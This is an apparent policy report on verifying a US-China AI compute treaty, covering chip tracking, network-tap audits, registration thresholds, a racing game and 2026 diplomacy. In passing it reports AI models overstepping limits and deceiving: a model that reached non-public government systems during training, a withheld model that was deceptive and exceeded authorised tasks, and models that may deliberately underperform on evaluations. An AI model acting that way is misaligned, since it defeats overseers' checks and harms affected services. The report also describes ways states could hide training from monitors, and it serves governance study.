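| Power use and satellite images | Large undeclared data centres | Yes, for the largest | Days or weeks |
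| On-site inspection | Missing or extra chips | Yes | Months, mainly to train inspectors |
| Checking workloads | Training disguised as ordinary use | Only in early pilots | One year to several |
| Tamper-resistant chips | Unreported work on the chip itself | Not against a determined state | About three to nine years |
| Model evaluation | Unexplained gains in ability | In part | Already in use |
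| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects of any size | Yes, but nobody knows how well | Almost immediately |

### Finding the chips

Chips are the easiest part of AI to track because so few factories can make them. According to Scher and colleagues, Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three plants can run the process used for most AI chips. One company, ASML, makes the lithography machines these plants need, and two or three companies dominate production of the specialised memory these chips use. Inspectors at the plants could record each new chip and track it to a registered data centre. They would also need access to China's own chip factories, which are less advanced but growing.

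Factory tracking cannot find chips that companies sold before the tracking began, and smuggling despite American export controls shows how easily officials lose track of chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s to China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing power. CNAS (2025) put the number for 2024 alone at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips. Under a treaty, the Chinese government could help inspectors find these chips, but the chips would also give it an obvious way to cheat.

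Power use and satellite images can reveal the largest data centres. Scher and colleagues expect sites with 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find but are unsure about sites with 1,000. Researchers who rely on public information can miss much larger sites. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes a search by Epoch AI that can easily miss sites using less than 100 megawatts. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, a site just under that size could run roughly 70,000 H100s.

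Governments have better sources, such as electricity records and intercepted messages, but they miss things too. TweakTown's *Chinese AI companies plan new facility in China* relays a Bloomberg report on plans to install 115,000 banned Nvidia chips, partly in Xinjiang. Bloomberg interviewed people familiar with American smuggling investigations, and none of them had known about the project. Nvidia doubted that anyone could smuggle enough chips to build it.

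Once inspectors know where a site is, they can count its chips with existing methods. The model agreement suggests that they should be able to reach any registered cluster from an international airport within 12 hours, and it requires two weeks' notice before anyone moves chips. Advance warning would weaken inspections. Allen's *Written Testimony* to the US Congress cites a news investigation which found that smugglers warned of an inspection had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines. Inspectors would need to arrive unannounced and use identifying marks that owners could not copy. Even an accurate count would not show how the chips had been used.

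### Checking what the chips are doing

Training a model and using a finished one (inference) tend to produce different patterns of power use and network traffic. Software could look for these patterns without reading confidential data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests giving inspectors temporary access to a company's code so they can teach the software with correctly labelled examples. But a developer could make training resemble inference by running it less efficiently. If this only doubled the time or the number of chips needed, a government determined to break the treaty might do it anyway.

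A more reliable method would check the work itself without giving inspectors a copy of it. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* and *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describe a design that works roughly like this:

1. Devices on the data centre's cables, called network taps, calculate a "hash" of the data passing through. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data but does not reveal what the data says.
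2. The owner keeps the data, and the inspectors receive only the signed hashes.
3. The inspectors later choose some records at random. The owner must submit the matching data to a secure facility with no outside network connection.
4. Computers there repeat the declared calculations and disclose only what both sides agreed to disclose, such as whether the results match.

Random checks can catch cheating without much extra work. If a fraction *f* of the records are false and inspectors check *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

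1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

If 1% of the records are false, 300 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. This figure assumes that no data bypasses the taps and that repeating a calculation always exposes a false record. Baker and colleagues suggest catching work that the owner left out of the records by using power meters and other sensors to estimate how much computing the chips did, then comparing that estimate with the declared total.

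Engineers have not yet shown that all this works in a large data centre. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the company's pilot on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists open problems, including whether a tap would weaken the light signal in a fibre so much that it needed amplifying, and whether factories could make taps that keep up with the traffic. Chips also do not always produce exactly the same answer when they repeat a calculation, so the software must distinguish harmless differences from fraud. A later design, in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), places taps only on the cables between a cluster and the outside world.

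*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that, with a serious effort, governments could verify rules for data centres within a few years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* gives a shorter estimate of one to two years for the monitoring technology. Money is unlikely to be the obstacle. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate that the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

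Security features inside the chips might eventually give the most precise record of their computations. But each government would have to trust chips that its rival's suppliers might have designed or altered. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop features that a competent state could not easily defeat without risking exposure. Replacing existing chips might then take another four years, although Scher and colleagues hope engineers could modify them in one or two.

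### Testing models and asking people

If an agreement froze AI capabilities, a sudden improvement in new models would suggest that someone had broken it. Inspectors can already test for such improvements, but only in models that developers show them. A high score can justify investigating a developer, but a low score cannot prove that the developer complied, because the testing may have been poor or the model may have deliberately underperformed.

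*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 methods that could help enforce a ban on research. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective at detecting secret projects. Governments could pay informants and offer asylum to their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Inspectors could also interview researchers, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows them to interview factory staff, but existing lie detectors are too unreliable to establish whether someone is telling the truth.

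These programmes need little new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about a secret project and how loyal or frightened those people are. The Soviet biological weapons programme had a huge staff, yet it stayed largely hidden for years. A secret AI project could be much smaller, especially if AI did most of the research. Scher warns that once models can do this work well enough, anyone breaking the agreement will need only chips and very few human experts.

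### Why the two limits have to match

MIRI's registration size and its training ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP depend on each other, because a larger unregistered cluster would reach the ceiling sooner. The time a cluster needs is

*t* = *C* / (*n* × *r*),

where *C* is the limit in FLOP, *n* is the number of chips and *r* is the number of useful operations each chip performs per second. At 4×10¹⁴ operations a second each, 16 H100s together perform 6.4×10¹⁵. Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP would take them about 1.6×10⁸ seconds, or five years, whereas 10,000 H100s would need only three days.

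The drafters reached their own figure of two years for 16 chips by assuming that developers train with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, and that they use half of the chip's maximum speed. Each chip would then do about 9.9×10¹⁴ useful operations a second, two and a half times the slower rate.

| Number of H100s | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP at 4×10¹⁴ operations a second each | Time at the model agreement's faster rate |
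|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 2 years |
| 100 | 9½ months | 4 months |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 28 hours |

If governments registered only clusters with more than 1,000 chips, the owner of an unregistered cluster could exceed the training limit within a month. Drafters should therefore decide how long an illegal run would have to take to be impractical, and set the registration threshold to match. For an illegal run to take at least five years at the faster rate, governments would have to register every cluster with more than six chips.

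The same calculation shows a weakness in MIRI's draft, which limits further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP. At the drafters' own rate, 16 unregistered chips could reach this limit in 73 days. Someone could therefore download an openly released model and illegally modify it in less than three months without registering a chip. Inspectors would have to learn about this from informants or spies.

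### What wears the limits down

Suppose that better methods made training ten times as efficient. Developers could then achieve with 10²³ FLOP what had previously taken 10²⁴, and 16 H100s would need six months instead of five years, or 73 days at the faster rate. For 10,000 chips, the time would fall from three days to seven hours. Governments could lower the training limit to 10²³ FLOP, but to keep the original five-year training time they would also have to register every cluster with more than 1.6 chips, which in practice means anyone who owned two or more.

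Training would become ten times as efficient in just over two years at the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, and in less than seven months at the 60-fold yearly rate suggested in a December 2025 MIRI post. A registration rule could therefore become obsolete before engineers finish developing tamper-resistant chips.

Monitoring chips would not be enough to enforce MIRI's ban on research that speeds up these improvements. Scher cites a study which found that developers used fewer than eight H100s to develop about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. That is less than half the number at which MIRI's draft requires registration. Another study he cites found that several of the most important innovations helped by different amounts in small and large training runs, so a hidden laboratory might not know which of its ideas were worth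 using. Inspectors could make secret discoveries less useful by checking the code of every large registered training run for unfamiliar methods.

Forecasters and campaigners disagree about how much protection counting chips would give. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a scenario in which the United States and China slow AI development together. In an online discussion of it, one critic thought researchers would probably find an algorithm that could produce superintelligence on modest hardware. Another commenter replied that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of computation. If the critic is right, no system for counting chips can work for long, however good its inspectors are.

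Developers might also spread a training run across many small sites. MIRI's original definition covered networked chips, but inspectors might not have noticed that clusters too small to register individually were connected. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a simulation of this problem and a change to the draft, which now also requires registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of specialised memory. MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of such a scheme and forces a cheat to use five times as many sites. The results are extrapolated from smaller published experiments, so advances in distributed training could weaken them.

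Inference, the computation models use when they answer, is harder to control than training, and a training limit does not cover it. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a model with a trillion weights at one byte each, so an unregistered cluster could run a very large model. Scher thinks monitoring inference would give high confidence only if it covered virtually all the relevant clusters. Openly released models make this harder because anyone can run them.

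A treaty would also have to deal with chips already in use. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cites an estimate that leading companies have produced computing power equal to 20 million H100s. Security features in new designs would not cover these chips, so engineers would have to modify, replace or guard them.

### How likely inspectors are to catch a secret project

Most published estimates give the share of chips that governments could find, not the chance that they would catch a country cheating. The *AI 2040* forecasters believe the United States and China could trace 98.5% of existing chips through sales records and the size of large data centres. They assume a rival would hide the remaining 1.5% and use it to build the most dangerous military AI it could. According to Astral Codex Ten, whose author contributed to the scenario, the forecasters calculate that this hidden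 project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

The forecasters' estimate that governments would find 98.5% of chips may be too optimistic. Epoch AI's middle estimate for smuggled chips is about 3% of the world total cited by ChinaTalk, twice the 1.5% that the forecasters expect governments to miss. Investigators might trace many of these chips with China's help, but the forecasters are supposed to assume that China cheats. In *Additional research for Plan A*, they call their analysis of secret projects a best guess and say that team members had different intuitions and remain substantially uncertain.

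Failing to find 1.5% of chips would also matter much more under MIRI's treaty than under Plan A. Under Plan A, legal projects keep advancing with far more computing power, so a small secret project falls behind them, whereas under MIRI's treaty legal projects stop advancing. ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to about an eighth of the world's computing power, equal to about 2.5 million H100s. If China hid 1.5% of that, it would have the equivalent of 37,500 H100s, enough to break MIRI's training limit in less than a day. One such run would probably not produce a superintelligence, since MIRI deliberately set the limit low, but the project could start a larger one the next day.

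Other estimates are less precise. MIRI considers it "highly unlikely" that anyone could hide a large training run spread over many small sites, because tens of thousands of sites would need maintenance and at least one technician would probably report them. A commenter on Plan A gives spies a more than 70% chance of discovering a secret project, but assumes that the great powers have already begun dismantling their chip industries. Scher gives no probability of detection and says the evidence is mixed.

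Inspectors would also have to find a secret project in time. If the project had a 10% chance of exposure each year, it would have a 65% chance within ten years. That might be enough to deter a cautious government, but 10,000 hidden chips could exceed the training limit in three days. The month or so that nuclear inspectors allow themselves would be far too long. AI inspectors would have to find the chips before anyone used them, because by the time they discovered an illegal model, its owners could have copied it.

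### Two tests that governments could run now

Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes and for "red teams", specialists who try to defeat a system so that its designers can fix it. Cankaya would begin by fitting taps to a data centre that runs existing models but doesn't train new ones. Governments could combine these suggestions in a trial at a working data centre with at least 1,000 chips. A red team would have several months to hide forbidden training among ordinary work, without telling the inspectors when. The organisers would record how many hidden runs the inspectors caught, how often they raised false alarms, how much the inspections slowed the data centre and whether any confidential information leaked.

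If the inspectors caught all 30 of a red team's independent attempts to evade them, governments could be about 95% confident that the inspectors would miss fewer than one in ten similar attempts. The red team should include both Chinese and American specialists, since neither government is likely to trust a system that only the other has tried to break.

A separate trial could measure how well inspectors find hidden chips. A willing government would hide clusters of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 chips around its territory and give foreign inspectors 120 days to look for them, the time that MIRI's draft allows for registration. If they missed most of the clusters with 1,000 chips, nobody should expect them to enforce a limit of 16 chips. Success would be less conclusive, because a government that was cheating could threaten its staff, falsify electricity records and keep inspectors away from the right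 buildings.

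## Whether rival governments and companies would agree and comply

Inspectors can only check an agreement that rivals have signed. Whether rivals sign and then comply depends on what each expects to gain by racing. A simple game with invented numbers shows how much their decisions depend on their beliefs about the danger.

### A race between two players

Two governments, or two companies, each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or hold back. Winning alone is worth 100. If both hold back, each gets 50. If only one races, the other gains nothing. If both race and avoid a disaster, each has an even chance of winning. If there is a disaster, both lose 100, whoever caused it.

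Suppose the chance of disaster is 15% if one player races and 30% if both do. Racing against a rival who holds back is then worth

0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × 100 = 70,

which is more than the 50 from shared restraint. Against a rival who races, racing is worth 0.70 × 50 − 0.30 × 100 = 5. Holding back is worth −15, because the player still suffers any disaster that the rival causes. Racing pays in both cases, so both players race and get 5 each when they could have had 50.

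The table adds a more dangerous case.

| Chance of disaster | Own choice | If the rival holds back | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% if one races, 30% if both do | Hold back | 50 | −15 |
| 15% if one races, 30% if both do | Race | 70 | 5 |
| 40% if one races, 50% if both do | Hold back | 50 | −40 |
| 40% if one races, 50% if both do | Race | 20 | −25 |

At 40% and 50%, each player does best by matching the rival. Holding back is better if the rival holds back (50 against 20), but racing is still better if the rival races (−25 against −40). So neither player has a reason to change course when both hold back or when both race.

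The switch comes when a lone racer's chance of causing a disaster passes 25%. If *W* is the value of winning, *R* the value of shared restraint and *D* the cost of a disaster, racing against a rival who holds back pays only while that chance is below

(*W* − *R*) / (*W* + *D*) = (100 − 50) / (100 + 100) = 25%.

Each government acts on its own estimate of the risk, even if that estimate is wrong. Suppose one government believes the risks are 15% and 30%, while its rival believes they are 40% and 50%. The sceptical government will race regardless. The worried government can see this, so it races too, even though it expects a payoff of −25. One sceptical government is therefore enough to start a race, and scientists can't prevent it by convincing only the government that was already worried.

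Two governments that fear a race still need some trust in each other to hold back, but they need less the more dangerous they both think a race is. Let *q* be the probability, as one government judges it, that its rival will hold back. At risks of 40% and 50%, holding back is worth 50*q* − 40(1 − *q*) and racing is worth 20*q* − 25(1 − *q*), so holding back is better if *q* is above one third. The threshold rises to two thirds at risks of 30% and 40%, and falls to one sixth at 50% and 60%.

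If neither government thinks the danger is great, trust doesn't help, and an agreement needs penalties. At 15% and 30%, a government gains 20 by breaking a shared promise. A penalty above 20 would remove the temptation if inspectors caught every breach, but it would have to be above 40 if they caught only half.

### What the game leaves out

The 25% threshold depends on the invented payoffs. If a disaster were ten times as bad as winning is good, the threshold would fall to about 4.5%, and a government that put the risk at 10% would prefer shared restraint. Raising the value of shared restraint from 50 to 80, for example by sharing the benefits of existing AI, would lower the threshold to 10% even if everyone's estimate of the risk stayed the same.

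The players are also equals, unlike the United States and China. Suppose instead that one would win 80% of the races that avoid disaster, and that the risk of disaster is 15% if one player races and 30% if both do. If both race, the expected payoff is 26 for the leader and −16 for the follower, who would do slightly better by holding back (−15). The follower therefore has good reason to ask for restraint. But it would gain even more if the leader stopped while it secretly carried on, so the leader cannot tell from the request alone whether the follower is sincere.

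Rival governments and companies can slow down by degrees and reconsider every few months. Restraint is easier to sustain because each can start racing again if another breaks an agreement. This protection fails if a single breach would give the violator a decisive lead.

The game leaves out any third developer, which might continue while the two leaders hold back. It also treats each government as a single player, although a country's companies race against one another and its president may disagree with his advisers. It assumes that shared restraint carries no risk, and it gives no weight to people in other countries, who would suffer from a disaster but have no chance of winning.

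### What Trump and Xi have agreed

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but no second round followed. When Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, they discussed shared safety standards but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). The US trade representative said that chip export controls had not come up. The two sides did agree at the meeting to hold new talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026).

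Those talks began in September, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. China's commerce ministry called this the two countries' first dialogue on AI (Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Afterwards both governments announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, to meet in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) adds that they agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, but reports no major breakthroughs.

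The two governments described the same agreement in different words. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese announcement refers only to artificial intelligence (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). The difference would matter if someone later argued that an incident involving an ordinary model was not a "super intelligence" incident, so nobody had to report it.

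Neither the U.S. nor the Chinese government has said publicly which incidents would warrant an alert, who will staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Christopher LaRoche warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

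A recent case shows why the definition matters. In June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government service that publishes health insurance statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. China was not the victim, so the United States could reasonably decide it had nothing to report. But a Chinese official would want to know about the incident to judge whether American AI agents might do the same in China.

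### What happened in November

It is unclear whether the formal November round took place. On 8 October, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the first meeting would be and whether senior officials would attend, and the spokeswoman referred the question to the responsible department (Wallstreetcn, *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？外交部回应*, 2026). By 17 November, the governments had not announced a date. A week later, Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article in the Chinese publication Caixin, described the next dialogue as set for November but mentioned no result.

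The leaders themselves discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, Bessent had raised expectations of a dialogue there in which the two countries would share methods of testing models and create the alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The leaders may have treated their own roughly hour-long conversation as a substitute for the formal round.

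Three accounts of that conversation differ. Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" AI makes, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi asked for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and for AI to stay under human control, but does not mention military decisions. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC that both leaders thought "minimum guardrails" were a good idea but had not discussed what "minimum" meant.

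Official summaries are selective, so China's silence does not prove Bessent wrong. Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and Bessent's account would extend that principle to other major operations. But until the two governments publish the same text, either can later claim that it promised less than the other says it did.

The United States and China kept competing that same week. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers rent. After the summit, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that these disputes remained despite the meeting's warm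 tone.

In terms of the game, an incident channel is worth having at any level of risk. A government that intends to race still wants to know whether an intrusion from a rival's laboratory was an accident. The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, which is a good reason to finish it, but it is little evidence that either side would slow down. It is also compatible with the American refusal to accept global governance of AI, because each government would still make all its own decisions about development.

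### China's position

China presents itself as more cooperative than the United States. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called dialogue with the United States "an important pathway for global AI for good" and said the UN should have a central role in governing the technology (Anadolu Agency, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026). In November, after the United States signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine countries, another spokesperson said that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that nobody should form exclusive groups around it (China News Service, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*, 2026).

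In July, however, China launched its own group, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology", which Roytburg reads as a criticism of American chip controls. Loosening those controls was one of Xi's main requests in Washington, and China would probably expect some relief from them in return for accepting limits.

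Chinese companies also release many of their models openly, and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face gave the Security Council an example of the benefits. When OpenAI's agents attacked his company, the safeguards in closed American models blocked his team from using them for defence, so it used an open Chinese model instead. His example is a good argument for giving defenders access to capable models. Because many Chinese models are open, an agreement restricting open releases would burden China more than OpenAI or Anthropic, which sell access to closed models.

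The most specific Chinese proposals come from Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* suggests that the two governments should:

- define a major risk and decide which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control;
- settle which incidents they must report, how quickly and with what information;
- decide what happens if one of them fails to report;
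- bring more countries into the discussion.

These suggestions address most of what the September agreement left open, and a consequence for failing to report would mean that reporting was no longer purely voluntary. However, they are commentary, and the Chinese government has not committed to them. The article also says that Chinese negotiators ran short of time in September and left specific problems for November, which may partly explain why the announcements were so vague.

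### Why some doubt China

Chinese officials say that AI should always stay under human control, but this principle doesn't require anyone to stop developing it, because a laboratory can claim to control a model until it loses control. Trump said in September that China shared his wish to leave AI as it was. Although the two sides' positions sound opposed, both could keep to them without slowing any training run.

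Stan reports that Beijing described the American companies' proposal for a slowdown as fearmongering. If Chinese leaders believe that, they may think the risk is far too low to make restraint worthwhile, as Trump appears to. They might also suspect that the leading companies want to stop the competition while they are ahead. Chinese leaders could hold either view and still support safety talks.

Washington licensed about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each, but by July very few had arrived, and in September Chinese customs was still blocking them. Bessent attributed weak demand to China's effort to build its own chips, which he thinks are probably many years behind. China's refusal of chips it could legally buy suggests that it values independence from American suppliers more than faster AI progress now. It could be preparing for a long race, but this could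 equally be a sensible precaution by a country that American export controls have already hurt.

American sceptics have less evidence about what China would do under an agreement, because the United States and China have never had one that limited AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, proposes starting with small exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, and warns that distrust could hinder even those. Chinese companies failed to keep the Seoul pledge, which is some reason for caution, though several Western companies broke it too.

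Governments may also join talks for reasons that have little to do with restraint. Former American officials told Chow that the dialogue gives Washington valuable insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities, and China can learn about the United States in the same way. Even so, in the game, a government that learns its rival is holding back has more reason to hold back itself, at least if it already fears the technology. But if it learns that the rival is far behind, it may feel safer racing.

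### What the companies have done

When Altman and Amodei addressed the Security Council, ABC News noted that both had released new models within a week of calling on the industry to pace frontier development. This was not strictly a breach, since they had asked for a coordinated slowdown and neither had promised to stop alone. Their companies had also presumably finished most of the work on those models before the appeal. Still, delaying the releases by even a few weeks would have backed the appeal with a sacrifice and given rivals a reason to respond.

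OpenAI did give up a product soon afterwards, abandoning the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

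OpenAI lost a planned release while its competitors kept selling, which is better evidence of restraint than any of the declarations. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company says that stricter requirements are slowing its releases more generally. It had also paused some training in July.

The sacrifice was small, however. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited only weeks. A model that deceives users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so even a company unconcerned about extinction might have withheld it to protect its reputation. In the game, holding back means giving up a chance to win, which OpenAI did not do because it could still train its next model.

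Both companies now say they would support a pause if their main competitors stopped on the same verifiable terms. A company that thought the risk was above 25% would have good reason to say this, because it would hold back if its rivals did. But a company that thought the risk was low could say the same thing, knowing the conditions were unlikely to be met. Observers could tell the two apart only if a rival offered to meet those conditions.

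### The antitrust problem

Companies that want to slow down together also face a legal risk. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. The Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) also reports that Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks, and that Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for one.

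American law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are particularly hostile to competitors who agree to limit what they sell. Good intentions may not excuse such an agreement. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The society had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, and the court held that it could not defend the ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies that agreed not to release a stronger model before a certain date might have to make a similar argument.

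The subscribers still have to show an agreement. Executives can publicly express the same opinion without conspiring. American law also generally protects competitors who jointly ask the government for new rules, even rules that would reduce competition. On the public facts, much of the September appeal looks like that kind of request. But a private plaintiff who wins can collect three times the damages, so even a weak case may lead company lawyers to advise against meetings.

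Altman and Amodei may both be right, because they could be thinking of different kinds of cooperation. Companies can probably warn one another about an escaped agent or compare safety tests with little legal risk, as long as they don't discuss prices or launch dates. Agreeing on the pace of development carries much more legal risk, and Amodei's waiver would reduce it only if the government made the waiver broader than "safety talks" suggests.

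Under a broad antitrust waiver, companies could use the same meetings in which they agreed to delay a hazardous model to keep prices high or exclude a cheaper competitor. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Chamber is a business lobby, so the experts' opposition does not simply reflect hostility to companies.

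Without waiting for Congress, companies can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a specific plan. The answer would not bind private plaintiffs or foreign regulators, but the request would show that the companies had a plan. Antitrust law is a serious obstacle to a slowdown that companies arrange themselves but a minor one to a treaty, because companies that slowed down on a government's orders would be obeying the law instead of conspiring.

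### Acts that would show willingness

A government or company can easily say it will hold back even if it doesn't plan to, so its statements are weak evidence of what it would do. Rivals would learn the most from actions that they can see and that would seriously hinder anyone who secretly intended to race.

| Who | What they have done so far | What would show real willingness |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Proposed an incident channel | Warn China promptly about an embarrassing failure at an American company, and let Chinese specialists help inspect an American data centre in a trial |
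| China | Called for human control and a central role for the UN | Report a failure at a Chinese laboratory, and help inspectors trace smuggled chips and count new ones at Chinese factories |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Backed a conditional pause; OpenAI also withheld a flawed model | Name a measurable trigger for stopping, then stop training when it is reached and let outsiders confirm it |
| Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and the leading Chinese developers | Signed some earlier pledges, with a mixed record | Accept the same conditions for a pause in writing |

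A government that shares an incident report gives its rival information about a weakness, and one that opens a data centre to inspection accepts some risk of spying. A government planning to cheat would be reluctant to do either, though it could report an unimportant incident or open a harmless site. Repeated acts would therefore be better evidence of good faith than one well-publicised gesture. Some would also have to be public, since an alert that only two officials see cannot reassure a legislature or a rival company. The two governments could publish how many alerts they exchanged each year without giving details.

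Amodei suggested to the Security Council that governments build trust in stages. They would begin with a rule that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then develop ways to verify one another's promises, and then set up a global alert system. Neither Washington nor Beijing would give up much by accepting the first rule, so signing it would prove little about their commitment, whereas letting the other side check compliance would be a harder test.

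A government that wants an agreement may still take hostile steps. The United States could tighten chip controls to improve its position in negotiations, and China could build its own chip industry in case the talks fail. Refusing to define a reportable incident after several meetings would be a better sign of bad faith, because a definition reveals no technology and both governments say they want the channel. Trump and Xi should have another chance to agree on a definition in mid-December, when they expect to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.
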